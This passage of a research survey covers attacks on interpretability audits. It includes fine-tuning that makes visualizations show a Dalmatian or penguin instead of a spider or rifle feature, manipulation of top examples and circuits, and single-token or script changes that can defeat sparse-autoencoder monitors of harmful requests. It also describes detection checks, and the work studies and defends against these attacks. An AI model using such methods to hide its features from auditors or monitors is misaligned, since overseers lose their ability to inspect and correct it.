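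The preservation loss uses real photographs x:

L_P = w · average of (f_new(x) − f(x))² + (1 − w) · average of ‖g_new(x) − g(x)‖².

Here f is the activation of the target unit and g the activations of its whole layer. The target unit gets an extra weight w because the manipulation disturbs it more than the rest of the layer. A small share of a large training set is enough, between 0.1% and 10% for ImageNet.

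L_P is stricter than the classification loss that Heo and colleagues used to manipulate saliency maps, because two networks can have the same accuracy but quite different activations.

### A wolf spider that looks like a Dalmatian

The main ImageNet experiment attacked the "wolf spider" output unit of a ResNet-50, using a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball as the target. The table gives results for several values of α. AUROC is the probability that a random wolf spider photograph activates the unit more than a random photograph of something else. The last two columns are cosine similarities between CLIP vectors, averaged over 100 searches.

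| α | Accuracy | AUROC | Similarity to the Dalmatian photograph | Similarity to the words "wolf spider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 76.07% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 75.77% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 0.64 | 75.13% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 71.52% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 52.09% | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 30.19% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
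| 0.01 | 0.14% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The attack does almost nothing at α = 0.70 and succeeds at 0.64, where it lowers accuracy by one percentage point. A very low α ruins the network without producing a Dalmatian. Bareeva and colleagues suspect that such strong changes create other peaks, away from the target, where the search gets stuck. They also suggest that the network cannot represent the Dalmatian without its original features.

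At α = 0.64, the visualization shows the Dalmatian's eyes, the pattern of its fur and the green of the tennis ball, but not the photograph's layout. An auditor would still be unlikely to guess that the unit detects spiders.

AUROC is a lenient test of whether the unit has kept its function. At α = 0.40 the AUROC is still 1.00, although the network's accuracy has fallen to 66.58%. The unit may rank spiders above everything else even if its activations have changed a good deal in other ways.

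Bareeva and colleagues also attacked the first ten output units in the same way, which raised the similarity of those units' visualizations to the Dalmatian from around 0.5 to between 0.65 and 0.72. The attack on the spider unit had barely changed the visualizations of those ten units, with "hammerhead" the clearest exception. Attacking a vision transformer turned the visualization of "broccoli" into sea-lion-like shapes on rocks. The attack also changed the output of MACO, a newer visualization method popular for transformers, although it did not specifically target MACO.

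To test the effect of size, Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 11 to 19 layers and four widths, and tried to make the "cat" unit's visualization look like a goldfish. They measured the perceptual distance between the visualization and the target image, which is 0 for identical pictures. The narrowest 11-layer network reached a distance of 0.17 and lost 51 points of accuracy. The widest 11-layer network reached 0.03 and lost 5 points, and the widest 19-layer network reached 0.02 and lost 2. A larger network has more room to store the target image without disturbing anything else. If the trend continues, the larger networks people most want to audit will be easier to manipulate than these.

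The choice of target matters too, at least when capacity is limited. On a ResNet-18 with a "gondola" unit, natural images worked better than a plain pink picture or a sketch, and the best target was a bird on water whose outline resembled a gondola. An attacker can't use just any picture for a network like this one, but a natural photograph that shares something with the unit's real feature is a good choice.

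### The rifle and the penguin

A more realistic case involves a direction in a layer instead of a single unit. Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector by training a small classifier on top of CLIP's unchanged image network. They labelled every assault rifle in the training data as "non-weapon". The detector classified all the rifles as non-weapons and recognised 99.30% of other weapons.

No single unit in this network represents rifles, so the visualized feature is based on a concept vector at one of the later layers. This vector is the difference in average activations between 27 hand-picked rifle pictures and 500 random ImageNet pictures. The feature is the dot product of the vector with the layer's activations. In the original network, its visualization clearly shows a rifle.

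They then fine-tuned the network with a photograph of a gentoo penguin as the target, which took about five minutes. The preservation set contained well under 1% of ImageNet, plus 200 pictures of rifles and 200 of gentoo penguins. Here w was 1, so the preservation loss held only the layer's rifle direction in place.

| | Original | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rifles classified as "non-weapon" | 100% | 100% |
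| Other weapons classified as "weapon" | 99.30% | 98.04% |
| AUROC of the direction for rifles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of the direction for penguins | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of the visualization to the penguin photograph | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The visualization now shows a penguin of the same species as the one in the target photograph, with a similar pose and background, though it is not the same penguin. The direction separates rifles from other pictures as well as before. It also responds slightly more to penguins than it did, so the penguin has some basis in what the direction detects, but an AUROC of 0.62 is a weak preference compared with 1.00.

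Bareeva and colleagues imagine an auditor who splits the network's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, interprets each feature by its visualization alone, and measures how much each feature contributes to a decision. In the original detector, the auditor would find a rifle feature that pushes towards "non-weapon" and discover the flaw. In the manipulated detector, the visualization of the same feature shows a penguin, so its push towards "non-weapon" would raise no suspicion.

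They did not train a sparse autoencoder for this test, so the attacker knew exactly which vector the auditor would visualize. An architecture fixes its units in advance, but an auditor who computes directions independently may get a somewhat different vector from the one the attacker targeted. It is not known whether the penguin would still appear in that case. The detector's decisions would still reveal the flaw to any auditor who tests it on photographs of rifles.

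### Top-activating examples as a check

L_P holds the unit's activations on photographs nearly constant, so the photographs that activate the unit most should also stay nearly the same. Bareeva and colleagues therefore propose comparing the visualization with the top-activating examples from a real dataset. A mismatch, such as a penguin in the visualization and rifles in the photographs, indicates a problem.

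For both the rifle direction and the spider unit, the nine most activating test pictures showed the same subject before and after the attack. Bareeva and colleagues also compared the top 100 before and after, dividing the number of pictures in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.84 for rifles and 0.56 for spiders, so about 91 and 72 of the 100 pictures stayed. No penguin entered the top 100 for the rifle direction, although the test set included 40 pictures of gentoo penguins. One Dalmatian entered the top 100 for the spider unit and ranked first.

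It is safer to look at many examples than at one or two. In some of Bareeva and colleagues' other experiments, the attack substantially changed the highest-ranked images, but a wider sample from near the top often recovered the original concept. They caution that this check may work less well when the test data differ from the training data.

The check succeeds because this attacker wanted the unit's responses to photographs to survive. An attacker with other priorities can change them.

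### Changing the top-activating examples

In a 2023 paper, Nanfack and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, to change its top-activating examples. Their loss keeps the outputs close to those of the original network but does not constrain the internal activations.

The push-down attack minimises each channel's squared activations on the ten training images that activate it most. For a single channel, setting its weights to zero would achieve this and lower accuracy by only 0.2 points. Nanfack and colleagues therefore attacked every channel of a layer at once, where zeroing the weights would destroy the network. In the last convolutional layer, images from other classes replaced nearly all the top examples of the channels they show, and accuracy was 56.2%, less than half a point below the original. The effect carried over to validation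 images, so the network had not merely memorised which images to suppress.

The push-up attack lets the attacker choose what the auditor will see. The loss raises the activations of 100 decoy images, such as goldfish, until they exceed those of all other training images. In many channels of the last convolutional layer, several or all of the ten most activating images were then goldfish, and the network's accuracy was 56.3%.

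An attack could change every channel's top images just by swapping features between channels, and an auditor would still find every feature somewhere in the layer. Nanfack and colleagues call this the whack-a-mole problem. To test for it, they took each channel in the original network and found the other channel in the edited network with the most similar top images. They divided that similarity by the corresponding similarity in the original network. The ratio averaged 0.96 for the push-down attack on the last convolutional layer, so the features had not moved elsewhere in any obvious way, though they acknowledge that the measure may be imperfect.

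The earliest layers were much harder to change. Few weights come before them, so fine-tuning has few parameters to adjust, and the network needs its edge and colour detectors in roughly their original form.

The new top examples are correct in a narrow sense, because they are the pictures that activate the channel most in the edited network. To measure how much of each channel's behaviour survived, Nanfack and colleagues ranked a set of images by activation before and after the attack. After the push-up attack, Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.65, so the channels still ranked most pictures much as before, and the goldfish at the top gave a misleading impression of the rest. After the push-down attack the average was 0.53, and it was close to zero for some channels. Those channels had become different units, and their new examples described them fairly.

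Nanfack and colleagues also tried the attack on a case of bias. In the layer before AlexNet's output, they found 200 units whose automatic descriptions referred to people, and fine-tuned the network so that those units had similar distributions of activation for pictures of men and of women. The units' top examples became more balanced by gender, and in one unit the ratio of the minority gender to the majority in the top 30 almost doubled. But the network's decisions barely changed. The gap between how often it recognised male and female baseball players fell only from 77 points to 73, and accuracy stayed at about 56.5%. A regulator who had no gender labels and relied on the top examples would have concluded that the network had become fairer.

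Top-activating examples also depend on the pictures that the auditor searches, and an attacker can alter those without touching the network. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) describes attacks on two methods that label units automatically. Network Dissection compares the regions where a unit is active with labelled regions of the pictures, and MILAN writes a description from the top-activating pictures. The attack makes small changes to pictures that lower the unit's activation where the true concept appears and raise it where the false concept appears. Altering less than 10% of the pictures changed the labels of more than 80% of units. The label of one unit in a scene classifier changed from "buses" to "beds".

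Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale, changed up to 28% of the labels in the deeper layers. Some of those changes are probably harmless. In the deepest layer tested, the descriptions before and after noise of this size had an average similarity of about 0.83, where 1 means identical, so many of them must have been the same or similar. The optimised attack is the more serious concern for an auditor who gets the test pictures from the developer.

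### Changing both at once

Each attack so far mainly changes one of the two explanations, the synthesised picture or the top examples. Gradient Slingshots changes the picture and keeps most of the top examples. The push-up attack changes the top examples instead. One of its edited channels had mostly goldfish among its top examples, while its synthesised picture still suggested cats. Nanfack and colleagues did not try to alter the synthesised pictures, so this result does not show that the pictures are harder to manipulate. But an auditor who compares the two explanations would catch either attack.

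Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, removed that safeguard with an attack called ProxPulse. It creates a region of high activation around a chosen natural image x*. The loss for a channel with activation f is the largest value of

log(1 + C/‖f(x)‖²)

over all pictures x within a distance ρ of x*, where C is a very large constant. That value belongs to the picture in the ball with the lowest activation, so minimising the loss lifts the weakest point of the region. Finding this point exactly would take too long, and the attack approximates it with a single gradient step from x*. Raising the whole ball catches the synthetic search as well as natural pictures that resemble x*.

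In AlexNet's last two convolutional layers, the attack changed both the synthesised pictures and the top examples, and most channels in a layer ended up with nearly the same pictures and examples. An auditor would surely notice hundreds of channels showing nearly the same picture, so in this form the attack makes the explanations useless but not convincing.

Bareeva and colleagues compared ProxPulse with their own method, Gradient Slingshots, on the wolf spider unit. At two settings of its balance parameter, ProxPulse cut accuracy to 69.03% and 58.51%, and similarity to the Dalmatian stayed at 0.53 to 0.54, no better than before the attack. They point out that nothing connects the ball around x* to the place where the search starts. The comparison probably understates what ProxPulse can do, because it was run by the developers of a rival method and ProxPulse was designed for whole hidden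 layers.

The attacks also differ in what they preserve. The table lists Gradient Slingshots on ResNet-50 at α = 0.64 and the others on AlexNet, whose original accuracy is about 56.5%.

| Attack | What the loss holds in place | Accuracy after the attack | Unit's behaviour on photographs | Synthesised picture | Top examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Slingshots, output unit | Activations of the unit and its layer | 75.1% (from 76.1%) | AUROC stays at 1.00 | Changed | Mostly the same |
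| Push-up, layer 5 | Network's outputs | 56.3% | Rank correlation 0.65 | Mostly the same | Changed |
| Push-down, layer 5 | Network's outputs | 56.2% | Rank correlation 0.53 | Mostly the same | Changed |
| ProxPulse, layer 5 | Network's outputs | 56.0% | Rank correlation 0.75 | Changed | Changed |
| ProxPulse, layer 4 | Network's outputs | 55.7% | Rank correlation −0.28 | Changed | Changed |

All of these attacks reduce accuracy by about a point or less, but they differ in how much they change the unit's behaviour. After ProxPulse, the average layer 4 channel ranked pictures in an order whose correlation with its original ranking was close to zero and slightly negative. Bareeva and colleagues object that such a method may alter the unit instead of its explanation, and for layer 4 the objection holds. In layer 5, the channels kept most of their original ranking but their explanations still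 changed, which fits the definition of manipulation much better.

The table also overstates the contrast, because the preservation loss of Gradient Slingshots covers the whole layer only when w is below 1. In the rifle experiment, the loss covered one direction. Bareeva and colleagues say that the effect on internal activations needs a more thorough analysis.

### Manipulating a circuit

If single units are unreliable, an auditor may prefer to look at how units connect. A circuit is a small part of a network that computes nearly the same activation for one chosen unit as the whole network does. A common way to find it is to score every kernel, the small grid of weights that connects one channel to another, by the average of

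|weight × derivative of the unit's activation with respect to that weight|,

and to keep only the kernels with the highest scores. The auditor then draws the surviving channels with their visualizations.

Circuits partly resisted ProxPulse. Nanfack and colleagues attacked the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and compared the circuit for channel 37 before and after the attack. The channel's own visualization changed completely, but at least half of the channels displayed in each earlier layer appeared in both circuits, and most of those looked the same. When they pruned all but 30% of the weights, the channel's original visualization came back. The attack had added a minor pathway that contributed little to the channel's activations on photographs, and pruning removed it. Pruning might therefore help detect manipulation, but they tested it on only a few channels, against an attack that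 was not designed to survive it.

They then designed CircuitBreaker, an attack on circuits. One part of its loss applies ProxPulse with the unit's original visualization as the target, to keep that visualization unchanged. The other part penalises kernels that scored high in the original network if they still outscore kernels that originally scored lower. The unit's resulting circuit contained largely different channels with different visualizations, while accuracy stayed about the same. The journal version, *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2026), reports that the correlation between kernel scores before and after the attack fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6.

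The new circuits may not be false, however. When more than half of the weights remained, a circuit from the manipulated network reproduced its unit's original activations about as well as a circuit from the untouched network. Fine-tuning seems to have moved the computation to other kernels, which the method identified correctly. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a unit has one true circuit, but it is a different failure from a visualization that shows a Dalmatian for a spider unit. The attack was also less effective when Nanfack and colleagues targeted several circuits at once while preserving the network's accuracy, so an auditor who traces many units would be harder to mislead.

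## Sparse autoencoders under small input changes

Someone using a language model through a chat window can choose the prompt but can't edit the model's weights or the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that an auditor uses to interpret its activations. An attacker who submits altered photographs to a classifier has similarly limited access, but small changes to a photograph can substantially change its saliency map. Li and colleagues tested whether small changes to a prompt can also substantially change which SAE latents are active.

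### One changed token

The attacks targeted two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, using pretrained SAEs for each. Each attack could either replace one token in the sentence or add one at the end.

The sentences came from four datasets, each with two contrasting groups:

- harmful requests and harmless questions;
- business and sports headlines;
- positive and negative film reviews;
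- sentences about the arts and about science.

Li and colleagues added the words "The previous sentence is about" to every sentence and took the activations at the last token, where the model should have a summary of the sentence. They defined the overlap between two sentences as the share of the k most active latents that the two have in common. They formed pairs with one sentence from each group and kept only those with an overlap under 30%, or under 35% for the smaller Gemma model.

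One adversarial token reduced the overlap in top latents between the altered sentence and the original to roughly 20–30%, about the level of the unrelated pairs. For example, the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" kept 23.8% of its top latents when "UITableView", a term from app programming, replaced "Depot". Attacks that aimed to imitate the other sentence in the pair could nearly double the overlap with that sentence.

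Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual latents on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of the latents they selected, and with about 90% when switching latents off. These figures average over attacks at every position in the sentence, so an attacker who picks the best position would do better. They consistently failed only when they tried to switch on the latents with the lowest activations, many of which are probably dead, meaning that no input activates them.

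Finding the right token requires the weights of the model and the SAE, which a user of a closed model doesn't have. But tokens that Li and colleagues found on one model also changed the latents of other models, though less strongly.

As a control, a language model replaced one word with a synonym, 50 times per sentence. The overlap with the original sentence's top latents fell to between 66% and 73%, so an ordinary word change removes about 30% of them. None of the individually selected latents switched on or off, but this is weak evidence that they are stable. The latents tested for switching off were the most active ones in the sentence, so they had the furthest to fall, and the latents tested for switching on were ones that even the attack could not activate.

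### Whether the meaning stayed the same

An explanation should change if the text has changed its meaning. Li and colleagues assume that meaning changes roughly in proportion to the number of edited tokens. In symbols, for two texts x and x′ that are d token edits apart,

L₁ · d ≤ difference in meaning ≤ L₂ · d,

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. One edit is then always a small change in meaning, provided that L₂ is small.

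The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding "not" reverses a sentence, while a good paraphrase can replace nearly every token and keep the meaning. Some of the attacks also moved the meaning toward what the new latents represent. When "Federated sales decline in August" became "Federated defenses decline in August", its latent overlap with a sports headline rose from 27.1% to 61.3%. "Defenses" fits a sports page better than "sales" does, so some of the new latents may be correct. Other attacks inserted code fragments or foreign words that made the sentence ungrammatical. A reader could usually still guess the intended meaning but would notice the change.

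The number of edits also poorly predicts how much the latents change. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, took 1,000 prompts and measured which latents changed consistently across several versions of each. In all 27 SAEs they tested, adding an irrelevant sentence or wrapping the prompt in a format such as "Prompt: …" had more effect than inserting punctuation or swapping a word, by a factor of about three on average. An attacker might therefore change the latents more with a harmless-looking preamble than with one strange token.

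Li and colleagues offer a second argument that the attacks don't substantially alter the model's internal representations. For each dataset they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to detect one broad concept such as "this request is harmful", then applied it to 600 altered sentences. The share of sentences in which the probe missed the concept rose by between 0 and 4.5 percentage points, and by no more than 2.3 points in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

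A probe for one concept can't establish that the activations have stayed the same. It computes p · h + c, where h is the activations, p a fixed direction and c a constant, so any change to h at right angles to p leaves its output the same. The activations of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so they can change in 2,303 independent directions without affecting the probe. Even along p, the activations can move a long way before they cross the probe's decision boundary.

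The latents provide evidence that the activations moved. In a request for a bot that posts inflammatory comments, replacing the word "a" with a Vietnamese word dropped one latent's rank from 3rd to 7,949th. A drop that large can hardly come from a tie at the cutoff, so the activations must have changed considerably in the direction the latent measures. A direct test would compare how far the activations moved with the typical distance between the activations of unrelated sentences.

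Judging by the probe result, a monitor that detects harmful requests with a probe on the raw activations would have kept working on nearly all the altered sentences, while a monitor that relied on a few latents would often have failed.

### Harmless rewording

An overlap of 20–30% should be compared with how much the latents change when nobody is attacking. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared 300 English sentences with paraphrases checked by native speakers. In Gemma-3-27B, the number of latents active on both versions, divided by the number active on either, averaged 0.63. If both versions activate the same number of latents, this means they share about 77% of them. The ratio was 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and 0.13, or about 23% shared, for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one.

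The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and text positions. But it suggests that harmless rewording removes about a quarter of the active latents, and that the attack by Li and colleagues changes them almost as much as substituting an unrelated sentence would.

Changing only a sentence's alphabet can sometimes stop a latent from responding to it. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one to the other without loss. Karne selected latents that responded to a sentence in both English and Russian and had labels describing its content, such as "political leaders". Near the end of the network, these latents missed the same sentence 25.6% of the time in Serbian Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic, compared with 7.3% for an English paraphrase. Their labels did not indicate that this would happen. Someone could try to evade a latent-based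 monitor by switching languages, without access to the model's weights.

Latents can also switch off when a text becomes more specific. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared sentences like "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Typically 20–60% of the latents active on the noun switched off when adjectives were added, depending on the layer and the number of adjectives, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. So an inactive latent is weak evidence that the concept in its label is absent from the text.

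Counting lost latents, like counting pixels in saliency maps, can exaggerate the change. If a latent for "gardening tools" replaces one for "hand tools", the overlap falls, but an auditor would draw much the same conclusion. A better measure would count latents with similar directions or labels as partial matches.

### Values and derivatives

Saliency maps and latents can both change sharply after a small change to the input, but for different reasons. The comparison below is inferred from their formulas, not from any of these experiments.

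A saliency map consists of derivatives, so it is fragile where the score is sharply curved. A latent starts from a value, its pre-activation

aᵢ = wᵢ · h(x) + bᵢ,

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's weights and constant for latent i. If the input changes from x to x′, the pre-activation changes by exactly wᵢ · (h(x′) − h(x)). For a small change δ this is about wᵢ · Jδ, where J contains the first derivatives of the activations with respect to the input. The second derivatives that make saliency maps fragile don't appear in this approximation.

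The activation function then decides whether the latent is active. The Gemma 2 SAEs use JumpReLU, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as

zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > τᵢ, and 0 otherwise,

where τᵢ is a threshold learned separately for each latent. The Llama 3 SAE uses TopK, which has no fixed threshold and keeps the k largest pre-activations. A latent is therefore fragile if its pre-activation is close to the cutoff, or if small changes to the input move the activations a long way in the direction wᵢ.

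Suppose latents A, B and C have pre-activations of 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00, and an input change raises C's pre-activation by 0.02 and leaves the other two unchanged. The table shows the values of A, B and C under three activation functions. For JumpReLU, all three latents have a threshold of 3.005.

| Activation function | Before | After | Length of the change in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 | 5.00, 3.01, 3.02 | 0.02 |
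| JumpReLU | 5.00, 3.01, 0 | 5.00, 3.01, 3.02 | 3.02 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 5.00, 3.01, 0 | 5.00, 0, 3.02 | 4.26 |

With TopK, a shift of 0.02 replaces one of the two active latents. C overtakes B, so B becomes inactive even though its own pre-activation hasn't changed. A stays active because it would have to fall by 2.00 relative to C to be replaced.

How much this matters depends on the angle between the dictionary directions of B and C. If the directions are at right angles, the reconstructed activations change by 4.26, and an auditor sees a different concept. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, the change is 1.35, and the two latents probably have similar meanings. If the directions are identical, the reconstruction changes by only 0.01, although the list now names a different latent.

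Low curvature doesn't prevent these changes. If a network is exactly linear, the curvature theorem guarantees that its saliency maps never change, but its activations can still shift by 0.02 and replace B with C. Smoothing the network's activation functions, which stabilises saliency maps, should therefore help latents much less. Latents are more stable if the network's activations move little when the input changes, or if the SAE's active latents are well above the cutoff.

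In this respect a latent resembles a class prediction more than a saliency map, since it changes when a value crosses a boundary.

### Near-ties at the cutoff

Near-ties are common, at least in some SAEs. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small older language model, and measured how often a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that each one kept the original meaning.

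Common latents nearly always survived. Rare latents, active on 0.5–5% of activations, often did not, and they survived less often as k increased. The table averages over SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents. A near-tie is a gap of less than 0.01 between the last latent kept and the first one dropped.

| k | Inputs with a near-tie | Rare latents that survive a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10% | 64.5% |
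| 64 | 27% | 59.1% |
| 128 | 54% | 49.7% |

Dictionary size made almost no difference once k was fixed. Reconstruction improved as k grew, so choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would favor one whose rare latents are less reliable. This unreliability is probably because most pre-activations are small and close together, so a larger k puts the cutoff where they are most crowded.

Huang and colleagues define a latent's margin as the distance between its pre-activation and the cutoff. In the top-2 example, A has a margin of 2.00 and B has a margin of 0.01. The researchers sorted the latents selected on the original texts into eight groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% were no longer selected after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group.

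The 94.1% probably overstates how often an active latent disappears. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs, so they evidently include every latent in the top 128. Some of those latents have negative pre-activations, which a final ReLU sets to zero, so they were never active.

A check on a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B gives cleaner evidence because it counts only active latents. After a paraphrase, 61.8% of the latents closest to their thresholds switched off, compared with 1.5% of those farthest above. Bolik and colleagues found something similar in their shovel examples. Among the lost latents that had been detectable in earlier layers, about 80% had pre-activations near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. The evidence for these latents had mostly faded below the threshold, rather than being suppressed by the adjective.

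The numbers from the GPT-2 experiment are hard to transfer because Huang and colleagues trained the SAEs on the activations of single tokens but averaged the activations over each whole text for the paraphrase test. Such an average is an unusual input for these SAEs and may produce more near-ties than an auditor would see.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had earlier found the opposite pattern. They showed a language model passages that activate a latent, had it write similar ones, and measured what share of the new passages activated the latent. That share was higher in SAEs with more active latents per token and lower in larger dictionaries. On average, it fell from 92–94% with about 65,000 latents to 85–87% with a million.

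The two findings may be compatible. Tian and colleagues started mostly from the passages that activate a latent most strongly, where its activation is far above the cutoff. Raising k lowers the cutoff and widens that margin. Huang and colleagues also counted weak activations, and a larger k admits more of those. If this explanation is right, an auditor can trust a strongly active latent more than one that barely passed the cutoff.

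Strong activations are not a complete safeguard, though. Of 1,347 latents that Tian and colleagues found highly interpretable, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages. People judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate such latents indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the latent. The latents were therefore missing text they should have responded to.

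### A repair for near-ties

Huang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training the SAE to leave a wide gap at the cutoff. This halved the share of near-ties but quadrupled the reconstruction error. Fewer latents were ever active, and rare latents were less likely to stay active when the input was paraphrased.

Their own method, pairwise rank stabilization, leaves the gap alone and tries to keep the same latents on the right side of it. During training it compares a text x with its paraphrase x′, and adds the penalty

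λ · average of max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

over the latents i that are active on x. B(x′) is a smooth combination of the highest pre-activations just below the cutoff on the paraphrase, with most weight on the largest. The penalty is zero once latent i beats these competitors by γ = 0.01, and λ sets its strength.

For GPT-2, on texts not used to tune the method, the survival rate of rare latents rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The rate rose from 92.9% to 94.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell from 64.7% to 63.9% for Gemma-2-9B.

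Part of the gain on GPT-2 may come from latents being active more often. In another test, the share of rare latents that stayed active on a paraphrase of the same text rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%. The difference between the two shares, which measures whether latents respond to meaning, barely changed.

The repair also addresses only near-ties. Huang and colleagues tested it on paraphrases, but the attacks by Li and colleagues can switch off even the most active latents in a sentence. Keeping a latent slightly above the latents ranked just below it is unlikely to help when one token can push it thousands of places down the ranking.

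Auditors can still use margins without retraining anything. A single pass through the SAE gives every pre-activation, so a tool could mark the latents that were narrowly selected and list those that narrowly missed selection. This would catch a swap like the one between B and C, but not a latent that an attacker has pushed from 3rd place to 7,949th, because auditors wouldn't read that far down the list.

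## Sparse autoencoders, edited models and tampered dictionaries

Changing a prompt leaves the language model and its dictionary unchanged. Attackers of older methods also retrained the network, altered the concept examples, or exploited the network's behaviour on artificial inputs. Each of these attacks has a possible counterpart for sparse dictionaries, but researchers have measured only some of them.

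### Many dictionaries for one set of activations

Just as accuracy could not decide between the scores x₁ and x₂, reconstruction error can leave the choice between two dictionaries open. Suppose that a model represents the day of the year as a point on a circle, h = (cos θ, sin θ), with 1 January at θ = 0°. One dictionary has four directions, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Another has the same four directions turned by 45°. Both compute their latents as zᵢ = ReLU(dᵢ · h), where dᵢ is direction i. For 31 January, at about 30°, they give

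first dictionary: h = 0.87 d(0°) + 0.50 d(90°)

second dictionary: h = 0.97 d(45°) + 0.26 d(315°).

Over the whole year, both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, at most two active latents at a time, and the same average activation. But an auditor who looked at the dates that activate each latent most would find latents for the start of January, April, July and October in the first dictionary, and for the middle of February, May, August and November in the second.

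Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they searched for the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

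Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 latents were shared, and 30% were shared for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 latents. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. The criterion is fairly lenient, since the two calendars above would just pass it (cos 45° = 0.71) although their latents peak six weeks apart.

Larger dictionaries and a higher number of active latents reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. ReLU dictionaries with a penalty on the size of the latents had more overlap than TopK dictionaries.

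Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting which passages activate it. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the unshared latents matter less to the model than one would expect from their number. The researchers trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. They compared only the dictionary directions, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Deleting some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's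 next-token predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, against 11.3% for stable latents.

This is reassuring for an auditor who wants a general picture of the model. It is less reassuring for one looking for a rare behaviour, because the unstable latents were active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

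Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions lie in much the same part of the activation space in every run. A classifier they trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. Different runs therefore seem to cover the same region with different directions. But the region is large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's, so we learn little about any single concept from the runs' agreement on it.

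Models may represent many concepts along curves, as they do the calendar. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges days of the week, colours, temperatures and years along smooth curves or surfaces, and that moving the activations along them changes the model's output smoothly. Each latent covered only part of a curve, and neighbouring parts overlapped. Among the latents for years, some indicated the decade, while others indicated the final digit and so became active every ten years. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries from different runs can divide the same curve differently and be equally valid. This explains the instability well and fits the results for GPT-2, but it is an interpretation of earlier findings and does not come from a comparison between runs.

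A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well and still be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK recovered nearly all of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them common ones. All four explained 71% of the variance, so this measure did not show which had recovered more directions.

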